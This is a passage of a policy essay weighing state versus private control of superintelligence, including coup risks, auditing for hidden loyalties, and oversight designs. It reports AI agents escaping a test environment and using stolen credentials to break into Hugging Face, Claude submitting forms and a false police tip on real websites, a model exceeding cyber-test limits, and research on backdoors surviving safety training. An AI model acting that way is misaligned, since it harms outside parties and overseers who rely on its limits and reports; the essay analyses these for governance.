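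Elections are slower still, although they set a date by which a leader must leave office. That date only helps if the people who count the votes and guard the capital keep following the law. South Korea's parliament voted down martial law in time in 2024 because the president had announced it on television and soldiers hesitated. A plot that used hidden loyalties would come without warning, and its soldiers might not hesitate.

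Private control isn't safe either. Companies also keep their strongest internal models secret, and no law requires them to tell Congress everything those models do. But a government that suspects a chief executive of trying to seize control can act against the company with powers it already has. Congress would find it much harder to act against a president whose project was classified and whose AI had already replaced the officials needed to carry out Congress's decisions.

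### Could anyone run the laboratories without their staff?

In June 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen gave a more practical reason not to fear nationalisation, arguing in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* that the US government could not take over the AI companies and run them effectively. He also pointed out that many of their best researchers were foreigners, whom the companies would now find harder to recruit. Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, replied that once the laboratories were automated, someone could run them without their current staff.

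Cowen did not explain his claim about nationalisation, but there is a good argument for it. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard observes that leading researchers are not motivated by pay alone. Meta hired some with offers worth tens of millions of dollars each and still did not catch up with the leading companies, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety. A government that seized a company might get its computers but lose the people who knew how to use them.

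Those people can still speak out together. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that in 2026 about 1,337 of them, including co-founders and chief scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. A forum post from the summer of 2026, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, says the companies' bargaining power may be an essential safeguard against totalitarianism and might survive even nationalisation.

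Curran's answer matters because this bargaining power depends on work that AI is learning to do. So far AI seems to have roughly doubled the pace of progress at the leading companies, which still leaves people a great deal to do. If AI did all of their research, a government would lose little by replacing them. A new owner would still need passwords, chips, electricity and people to repair the machines, but those people might be a few hundred technicians with no special knowledge of AI, who would be easier to replace than leading scientists.

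The same change would also free a chief executive from depending on staff, so Curran's point weakens Cowen's reassurance but doesn't support leaving AI in private hands. It does suggest that nationalisation would be more dangerous later than earlier. A president who took over a laboratory today would have to bargain with its researchers, who could demand rules and inspections in return for staying, but they would lose that leverage once their work was fully automated.

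### A project that becomes a world government

The philosopher William MacAskill and his coauthor Hadshar suggest in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI might gradually become a de facto world government, even if its founders had no such plan.

MacAskill assumes that developers can make AI do what they intend. The project must then decide whom its AI will obey, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If AGI quickly improves itself into superintelligence, the board gains a decisive strategic advantage. MacAskill thinks the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build its own army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, stop anyone else from building superintelligence, and take control of resources in space. It could choose to share its power, for instance by publishing the AI's weights, but nobody else could force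 it to.

A single project could dominate only if progress is fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one place. Bottlenecks could slow progress down, or competitors could soon catch up. MacAskill does not claim to know whether one project will dominate, but thinks the evidence does not rule it out.

He thinks a private company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over. A state project has no government above it, though other countries might still restrain it by threatening war or withholding parts of the chip supply chain until it shared the model weights.

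MacAskill nevertheless prefers a government-led project, partly because companies' rules were never designed to govern political power. An AI loyal to the chief executive would probably mean autocracy, and even one loyal to the whole company would give the largest shareholders control of the world. He also expects that the government would take over a successful company anyway, hastily and without involving other countries. His argument is persuasive if a project will dominate the world whoever owns it. But if domination can be prevented, private development has the important advantage that the government can stop a company, and nationalisation would give that up.

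MacAskill prefers government control, but he wants several governments to share it so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. He tentatively favours an international project overall, though he worries in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* that such a project might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

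The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. If an American monopoly became a world government, the other 96 per cent could not vote for their rulers, and most could not sue them. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the American Constitution. The export controls on Fable 5 gave some idea of how foreigners might be treated. They applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Two weeks later, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, the government let Anthropic give its stronger model, Mythos 5, to more than 100 American institutions.

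People outside the United States might still do well under a rich, generous monopolist, which could cure their diseases and never threaten them. But the political philosopher Philip Pettit would still call them unfree. In his account, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their lives at will, so even a slave with a kind master is not free.

MacAskill is less troubled by leaving people out. He would prefer a coalition of democracies to a global democracy, partly because the United States would never agree to a global one. He also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world multiplies it by only about ten. Worldwide voting might also make authoritarian rule more likely, he adds. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people considered rule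 by a strong leader or the military a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a coalition.

MacAskill's multiplication makes sense if the purpose of voting is to bring a variety of moral views into decisions. The argument is weaker if everyone has a right to a say in who rules them, because billions of people would still be left out. It also doesn't support a monopoly that ends in one person's rule. MacAskill wants countries outside the project to receive large benefits and believable assurances about their sovereignty, since they might otherwise steal the weights or attack.

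The American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945 did not lead to a world government, but that offers limited reassurance about superintelligence. The United States then needed soldiers to occupy other countries, and in January 1946 thousands of them demonstrated in the Philippines and Europe to be sent home. A government with an army of machines would not face such protests from its troops.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

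If AI replaces the people who used to refuse illegal orders, one solution is to build AI that refuses them too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law even when their users want them to break it. An AI soldier would then refuse to shoot a political rival, as the law requires human soldiers to do. The paper also proposes giving AI agents legal duties without treating them as persons with rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a precedent in Spain, where some entities that are not legal persons already have legal obligations.

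Hernandez Delgado is more doubtful about the technology. In experiments, capable models have deceived people and ignored prohibitions, so an agent might obey the law during tests and break it when nobody was watching. Proponents of law-following AI are also cautious. O'Keefe and his co-authors call their proposal only a first step, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still describe such AI as "plausibly desirable".

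The law can also be unclear, and a president's lawyers can interpret it in the president's favor. In 2002 the Justice Department secretly advised that interrogation methods widely regarded as torture were legal. An AI that accepted the government's reading of the law would have gone along with those methods, while one that relied on its own reading might refuse lawful orders. Someone other than the person giving the order should decide whose interpretation counts.

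Anthropic has tried a broader rule in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The company instructs the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, not every specialised version. Whoever controls training can also remove the rule, so it would be less effective against the project's director than against users who cannot retrain the model.

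### Checking for hidden loyalties

The usual answer to that weakness is independent auditing. Researchers at Anthropic showed why it is necessary in 2024, when they trained models to misbehave only in response to a particular cue and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some cases the training taught the models to hide it better.

A year later the company trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams of auditors to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. This is encouraging, but the auditors knew that something was wrong and nobody was trying to obstruct them. A superintelligence with a hidden loyalty would be much harder to examine, especially if the best tools for examining it were other models from the same project.

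Auditors of a state project would therefore need access to its most secret files and independence from the president. American law makes it difficult to have both, because the executive branch decides who gets a security clearance. Congress could pass a law that makes some auditors answer to Congress and protects their access. Without that protection, a president who wanted to hide something could withdraw the auditors' clearances.

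### Sharing access and dividing authority

Davidson and his co-authors also want projects to give several independent groups access to their most capable models. If Congress, the courts and opposition parties had AI as good as the president's, they could examine a classified programme or draft a lawsuit in hours instead of months. This is the most promising answer to the problem of speed, but it conflicts with keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands. Still, giving a few hundred officials supervised access would spread those capabilities far less than publishing the weights would.

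The executive alone should not decide who gets access. In June 2026 the government sent Anthropic a letter approving the institutions that could use Mythos 5. Some of those institutions may be entirely independent, but a president who feared opposition could leave opponents off such a list.

Other safeguards divide authority inside the project. Its rules could require several people to approve any change to what a model obeys, any use of an unrestricted version, or any order to a large number of military systems. Hastings-Woodhouse lists seven safety features for a state project. Davidson and his co-authors add that armies should buy AI from several suppliers, and that no one should command enough military AI to stage a coup. They advise governments to avoid a single project unless one is needed to reduce other risks.

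MacAskill suggests in *How to make the future better* that any powerful new institution should be explicitly temporary and need fresh authorisation to continue. Rome did this with its dictators, whose emergency powers normally expired after six months. The limit worked for centuries, until Sulla and then Julius Caesar had armies more loyal to them than to the republic. A time limit on a superintelligence project would also need someone strong enough to enforce it.

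Nobody has tested any of these arrangements against a head of state who controlled the leading AI. The closest precedent is nuclear weapons, which the United States has for decades barred anyone from handling alone. Two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile, so it is very hard for one of them to start a war, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The same rules would protect a superintelligence project well against a rogue engineer but hardly at all against the president.

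## Would officials or companies be the safer operators?

A president or chief executive who does not want to seize power could still run superintelligence badly. Accidents with dangerous technology often come from ordinary failings, such as ignoring a warning or putting a deadline ahead of a test. Whether officials or companies would be more likely to fail in these ways depends on what each gains from being careful and whether outsiders can find their mistakes.

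A government project could employ the same people as a private one. In the project that Aschenbrenner expects, AI companies' researchers might keep working for the same firms under government contract. The differences would be in who gives the orders, who pays, and who may inspect the work.

### Who has the right to decide?

Sam Altman has spoken in favour of a state project, even though it would probably absorb his company. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reported Altman's view that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", although Altman thought this unlikely to happen. He was answering questions online the weekend after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. He was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected executives more than officials who answer to Congress and the voters, and said he was terrified of AI companies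 that "act like they have more power than the government".

His argument is about legitimacy, meaning the right to make decisions that bind other people. Superintelligence would affect everyone, including people who never bought it. Voters can remove a president, but customers can only stop paying a company, which doesn't protect them from what it does next. This is a good reason for elected governments to have the final say on superintelligence. It is a weaker reason for officials to run the data centres, because governments can regulate an industry without operating it, as they do with airlines.

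Altman had an interest in the argument, since OpenAI had just signed its own Pentagon contract and faced a backlash over it. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) contrasted his respect for elected government with Anthropic's apparent belief that it has a moral duty to check the government when the two conflict. But Altman pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he thought it would violate the Constitution. Both companies therefore claim a right to refuse some things elected officials might want, though they differ over how often to use it.

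Voters can hold officials responsible only for what they know about. OpenAI published part of its Pentagon contract and said government rules prevented it from publishing the rest because the contract covers a classified system. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whose public comments Kahn reported, said nobody could judge how firm the contract's limits were without reading all of it. Bullock also pointed out that the Pentagon can change its policy on autonomous weapons at any time. Company secrecy causes the same problem, but the legitimacy argument is supposed to show that officials are better, and it is much weaker if voters cannot find out what officials agreed to.

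### Two proposals for public ownership

The security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders want the government to take over AI companies that investors abandon. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they argued in August 2026 that the two firms might never make a lasting profit. Models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, the best ones perform much alike, and Chinese developers give away models that are only slightly worse. If the companies collapsed, Congress could split each one between national laboratories, which would do the research, and public utilities, which would run the computers the way local authorities supply water or electricity. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

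The proposal depends on a collapse that has not happened, and buying Anthropic now would be enormously expensive for a government. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026 and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

Schneier and Sanders would also run their laboratories differently from a national-security project. They want models to be open and transparent, and researchers to make AI useful instead of pursuing AGI, a goal they call fanciful and antisocial. A government building superintelligence for military advantage would be pursuing AGI in secret. Someone could therefore accept everything in their essay and still oppose a US monopoly on superintelligence.

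They would cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let anyone who objected go elsewhere. If other laboratories were still hiring, the public ones could lose the people best able to spot a dangerous flaw, though the policy might be harmless if nobody else was building advanced AI. Several readers of the essay objected that they did not trust the current administration to use the laboratories for the public good, and one said he distrusted governments no matter who led them.

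Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to take over the AI companies without waiting for them to fail. Readers had mistaken his October column for a call to bail the companies out, so he wrote a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026). In it he says the owners should receive nothing, and he proposes using the Defense Production Act to confiscate the companies. He treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction and its ownership as a matter of sovereignty, and he hopes the American left will become comfortable with taking industries away from their owners.

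Ackerman's best evidence comes from inside the industry. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and cites another researcher who left Anthropic because he thought the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. He points out that the public cannot tell whether such people are describing a real danger or inflating the value of their shares. Either possibility supports putting somebody else in charge, or at least letting outsiders inspect the companies.

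Ackerman is less fair about a bill that Anthropic has drafted. He writes that the company would permit a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, or cause up to $1 billion of damage. But by his own account, those figures are the threshold at which regulators could block a model's release. That threshold does not make smaller harms lawful, although it is reasonable to ask why the company set it so high.

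The owners would have a constitutional right to compensation under his plan, and the Defense Production Act no longer includes a power to requisition property. The plan also conflicts with his objection that AI companies are embedding themselves in the national security state. The Act exists to serve national defence, so a president who used it to take control of a company would probably move the technology closer to the Pentagon. State ownership might not last either. France paid heavily to nationalise banks and industrial groups in 1982, and a new government began selling many of them four years later. A future president could likewise sell a state superintelligence project, perhaps to a friend.

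### Would politicians run AI badly?

Adam Thierer thinks politicians would damage AI even if they acquired it legally and paid in full. In his R Street essay, he argues that people discover which ideas work through competition. If officials owned the companies, they would have to decide which technical approaches to fund and which uses were acceptable, and firms would try to please officials instead of improving their products.

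Some of Thierer's evidence concerns governments that own only a small part of a business. The Trump administration received a special share in U.S. Steel when a Japanese firm bought it, and used its position to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer also cites reports by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that found politicians interfere in state-owned enterprises for their own purposes and sometimes use them for patronage. In an AI project, similar pressure might lead managers to build a data centre in a powerful senator's state or to keep a failing contractor. Either decision would waste money, and keeping the contractor would be dangerous if its job were security.

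Another of his examples weakens the case for regulated private companies as well. The economist Alfred Kahn observed that regulators responsible for an industry tend to protect the firms already in it. President Carter put him in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares and routes, and Kahn concluded that the only solution was to abolish it. Thierer accepts taxes and generally applicable regulations for AI, so his position depends on AI's regulators resisting the firms better than the airlines' regulators did.

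His warning about lost innovation matters less for safety than for prosperity, because a slower project can be safer if no rival is close behind. But the loss would be serious if it included ideas about safety, since independent groups tend to try different methods.

Thierer's point about speech applies most directly to a monopoly. People increasingly get their information from AI, and someone has to decide how a model responds to questions about an election or a war. If one company slants its model's answers, people can switch to another's, but under a government monopoly on the most capable AI they could switch only to weaker models. Thierer quotes Greg Lukianoff, who leads a free-speech organisation and fears that a government monopoly could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself". Thierer notes that the head of the Federal Communications Commission has already threatened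 broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war.

### What did the companies do in 2026?

Incidents at the companies gave critics plenty of evidence that they were not safe operators. In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had got round restrictions on data or submitted forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, when it should not have. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal.

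On 18 July, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which treated it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police first heard about it from Anthropic in October, almost 12 weeks later. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The tip did little harm, but the delay suggests that a company may not notice promptly when one of its systems misbehaves.

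Both companies reacted, but neither stopped development. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that they had released some models only to selected partners and had slowed or paused some releases and training.

A government body had a similar accident when Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether Anthropic's Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, as it normally did at the time, and the model was running without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking. The Institute published a report and changed its practice. Its staff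 are among the most expert AI officials anywhere and had no product to sell, so removing the profit motive would evidently not eliminate this kind of mistake.

Another concern is whether a company's staff can disagree openly. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. It said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had punished all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. ABC News reported no further details from OpenAI, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers feared the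 episode had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

They were still free to publish a letter and argue their case online, whereas someone who disclosed the same kind of information about a classified government project could go to prison.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

After the summer's incidents, both companies promised to let independent experts work inside them. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have roughly the same access as employees, with company laptops, desks and the internal tools that Anthropic's risk teams use. They may publish what they find. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic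 compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks.

OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by four organisations, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety training. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is allowed to tell the public about the limits on its work, a right it considers essential.

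Those limits are tight. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's September promise of employee-level access.

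Even the more generous arrangement lets the company decide much of what the public sees. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report on Anthropic's research, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could at least disclose the redactions and list much of what was missing.

A sole American project would have less reason for secrecy because it would have no domestic competitors to hide its methods from. Officials would still want to hide those methods from China, and they could classify the whole report. The companies' present openness could also end, since no federal law requires it and either firm could withdraw from its arrangement. Bank examiners are more useful because a bank cannot dismiss them.

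### The government's record with nuclear technology

The United States once had one agency both promote a dangerous technology and judge its safety. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission, which already made the country's nuclear weapons, to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and also to regulate it. Critics came to believe that the Commission put promotion ahead of regulation. At public hearings in 1972, testimony and internal documents showed that some of its specialists doubted the emergency cooling systems it was prepared to accept in power stations. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for civilian safety.

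A state superintelligence project would tempt officials to repeat the mistake, because the people building the system would know the most about it. Congress could create a separate regulator from the start. But the 1974 reform did not put the weapons plants, which are the closer comparison for a secret military project, under the new regulator. The agency that owned the plants kept judging most of its own safety. In 1988 Congress created an outside board to watch them, which can make recommendations but cannot fine anyone or close a plant.

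Hanford, one such plant in Washington state, made plutonium for weapons from 1944 until the late 1980s and left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have probably leaked. In December 1949 its operators released a large amount of radioactive iodine to test methods of detecting Soviet plutonium production. People living downwind did not find out until 1986. Cleaning up the site will take decades more and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

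Private contractors ran Hanford, so it was not purely a government failure. The first, the chemical company DuPont, worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government took responsibility for any damage. A company on those terms has little to gain financially from carelessness, but also little to lose if something goes wrong. Many privately owned chemical plants polluted rivers and soil in the same decades, so Hanford does not prove that companies would have been cleaner.

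Suing the government is also harder than suing a company. An AI company that harmed thousands of people would face lawsuits within days, but federal law protects officials' policy choices from negligence claims. In 1984 a federal judge found that officials had negligently failed to warn people near the Nevada nuclear test site about fallout. An appeals court threw out the ruling three years later because of that protection. Congress set up a fund for victims in 1990.

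Another part of the American government has done much better with reactors. The Navy has powered ships with them since 1955 and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover led the programme for about three decades, personally interviewed officers before admitting them, and insisted on high engineering standards regardless of cost. So a state operator can be very safe, even when it works in secret. However, Rickover's reactors changed gradually, and his engineers understood the physics well. Nobody understands advanced AI to that degree, and a superintelligence project would change its systems as fast as it could.

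### Do public bodies break more rules than private ones?

Individual cases can support either side, so larger comparisons are useful. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared how often public and private facilities in the United States broke the Clean Air Act or the Safe Drinking Water Act. They examined more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities.

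Public power plants and hospitals were 9 per cent more likely than private ones to be breaking the air pollution law, and 20 per cent more likely to commit a serious violation. Public water utilities committed 14 per cent more violations of health standards than private ones and were 29 per cent more likely to break the rules on monitoring. Regulators were about 20 per cent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that had broken the air pollution law than a private one that had done so.

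These are relative differences, and some of them are small. If 10 per cent of private plants were breaking the law at a given time, a rate 9 per cent higher would mean that about 11 per cent of public plants were. The researchers also could not assign owners at random. Public utilities may serve poorer places or have older pipes, and statistical controls may not account for all such differences.

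Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to how governments regulate each other. A fine gives a company's owners a reason to comply, whereas a fine on a city falls on taxpayers, and a mayor who raises water rates to pay for repairs may lose votes. Public bodies can also ask political allies to make the regulator back off. This explanation applies to AI better than the numbers do. Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, which are less powerful than the federal government. A federal regulator of a superintelligence project run by the president would face an operator with more political power than any city has, and the president could probably overrule or replace the regulator's leaders.

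Catherine Hausman studied private owners in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). When several states opened their electricity markets to competition around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's roughly 100 commercial reactors to independent power companies. Hausman compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that utilities kept. This method removes the effects of differences that existed before the sales and of industry-wide improvements. The safety measures included fires, unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors generated more electricity.

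Most of the sellers were private companies too, so this result does not prove that private owners are safer than public ones, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The sellers were utilities. States controlled their prices, and they could usually pass their costs on to customers. The buyers sold electricity at market prices, so every day a reactor stood idle cost them money. Hausman therefore tested whether a stronger profit motive makes a heavily regulated company careless, and found that it did not.

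This was probably because safety and profit coincided. Faults that endanger a reactor often shut it down first, and a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. In AI, safety and profit coincide only for faults that customers notice, which excludes hidden deception. The reactors' owners also had a strict federal regulator with permanent inspectors at each plant, and engineers had understood the technology for decades. Hausman's study is encouraging about private companies under that kind of supervision, but it gives little reassurance about AI companies, which can choose their own inspectors.

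### The case against secret development

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, argues that secrecy is dangerous no matter who owns the laboratory.

He estimated that the public typically heard of a new capability three to nine months after a developer first had it. He expects leaders to stay quiet about AGI for longer, because they will fear public anger, rivals speeding up and an order to stop. Secrecy will also be easier, since AI will replace many of the employees who might talk. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a smaller group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

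Kokotajlo distinguishes failures that an AI system leaves visible from failures that it tries to hide. Developers can correct visible failures as they appear, but a single hidden one could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its developers and has access to everything they use. He expects hurried developers to produce at least a few hidden failures. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that has the wrong goals while the people in charge believe it has the right ones.

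He also explains why a company would want the president to know about a secret project. A White House that learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but a president who had already agreed to the secrecy would see the whistleblower as a traitor. Government involvement could therefore make it harder for a warning to get out.

More reviewers might make it likelier that a hidden flaw is found. Suppose, for illustration, that each expert has a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw, independently of the others. Thirty experts would find it about 26 per cent of the time, and 300 would find it about 95 per cent of the time. The gain would be much smaller if all the experts used the same methods and those methods could not detect the flaw. Someone must also act on the discovery. Openness can also make review more independent, because outside reviewers have no career invested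 in the project.

The Soviet nuclear industry is an example of what Kokotajlo fears. By 1983 Soviet specialists knew that lowering the control rods into the type of reactor used at Chernobyl could briefly increase its power instead of reducing it. The operators there did not know this when they pressed the emergency shutdown button in April 1986. Independent scientists and foreign engineers could not have warned them, because the state kept such information secret.

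Kokotajlo used to think openness would intensify the race and help someone less careful win. He changed his mind because he came to believe the race was happening anyway and that Chinese intelligence would learn the important facts whether or not Americans did. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

He does not want developers to publish the weights. He proposes a middle course in which the public knows what the best systems can do and scientists can test them, while terrorists cannot copy them:

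- Companies publish their best internal test results once a system passes certain thresholds.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers can use every model that a company uses internally, under heavy monitoring.
- Each company publishes its reasons for believing that its systems are safe, and keeps them up to date.
- Employees may criticise those reasons in public without asking permission.

Kokotajlo is more confident of his diagnosis than of these remedies, and he accepts that they would let some dangerous people learn some things sooner. Openness could also help other American companies, which are less able to spy than China is. Anthropic gave this reason for removing evidence from METR's report. The argument is weaker if secrecy turns out to be impossible, for example because developers can train AGI only through millions of conversations with customers.

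A government monopoly could in principle adopt all four measures. It would have no American competitors, and Congress could write the measures into the law that created the project. But officials would have built the project to keep superintelligence out of foreign hands, and the measures would require them to let thousands of outsiders use it every day and let their own staff tell newspapers that it was unsafe.

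## Which arrangements lie between a state monopoly and a free market?

Kokotajlo's four measures would let outsiders check a secret project without giving them the weights. Other writers propose changing who owns the project, how much of the work it does, or what the law lets it do. Each design works only if the country or company with the strongest AI still has a reason to obey rules it accepted when it was weaker.

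### A state project with brakes

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the US government has already taken over AI development and asks how to make its project less dangerous. The government would train the models, hold the weights and decide who uses them. In the biggest change, Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions.

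Development would pass through formal checkpoints, where staff would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe. A separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each one. The project would halt if the board could not agree, whereas a company normally continues unless somebody finds a reason to stop. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

The board can only act on what it hears, so technical teams would report to it at regular intervals, after every large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at each doubling of effective computing power (a measure that also counts better methods), Anthropic's at each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at each sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, those rules would trigger six, three and two rounds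 of tests respectively. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A researcher who disagreed with the managers could object anonymously through a representative, and somebody would have to settle the dispute instead of just recording it.

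The other features are internal auditors, a division that tracks rivals' progress and prepares for crises such as stolen weights or a power grab inside the project, board-approved limits on how far AI may automate the project's research, and a programme to develop ways of verifying international agreements. The verification programme matters because, if the project found that it could not build superintelligence safely and had no way to verify a deal with China, it would have to either keep racing or trust China to comply.

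These rules mainly reduce the risk of losing control, and the small number of users limits misuse. The rules do little to reassure China. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a detailed plan for using any decisive advantage without resorting to violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty, but concedes that this may be impossible.

The rules depend on the board to prevent a seizure of power, and a president can get around it in several ways. In recent years the Supreme Court has widened the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Congress could respond by funding the project for only a few months at a time, so that money would run short if the president overrode a pause. That would work while the project still had to pay for chips, electricity and staff, but a president who already had superintelligence might find other ways to get them.

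### One trainer and many sellers

Tom Davidson of Forethought has suggested a smaller single project that would do only the initial training, or pretraining, which uses enormous amounts of data and computing power to produce a general model. Many private firms would then train that model further so that it follows instructions, carries out long tasks and refuses dangerous requests. Each firm would sell its own version.

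The design would end the domestic race to build the largest model and let one authority delay the next model for everybody. It would also prevent a single team from deciding what every AI in the country obeys. If the army bought models that three firms had adapted separately, a plotter would have to corrupt all three, or hide a loyalty in the original model that survived the firms' later training. Anthropic's 2024 experiment with planted behaviour suggests that a hidden loyalty could survive such training.

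But splitting development between these two stages divides power poorly. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from the later training, so firms could keep racing at that stage. The project could also secretly adapt its own model before any firm received it, and would then have a more capable system than any firm had.

A government could let each firm keep a copy of the model weights, or make firms work on the government project's computers. If firms keep copies, thieves have more places to steal from, but the firms can carry on if the project turns against them, which gives them some power to resist a leader who breaks the rules. Weights that stay on the project's computers are easier to guard, but the project can then cut off any firm it dislikes, and the firms must depend on courts to restrain a rule-breaking leader.

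### Private development under law

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code. The employees' letter that Jack Clark described followed in late July. In it they asked the US government for tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", CNN reported. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

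The letter asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, which is a weaker request than an immediate slowdown, so people who disagree about the danger could sign it. Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments have to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in advance, or they will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. His second essay on the subject, published on 30 November, outlined a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five requirements, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

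- Developers assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers examine the models and can block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- Developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
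- A model that crosses a capability threshold cannot go into training or use unless safety and security have improved to match.

Companies would still train the models, own the weights and sell access, but a public authority could stop them. The plan would fill the largest gap in the government's present powers, its lack of control over training.

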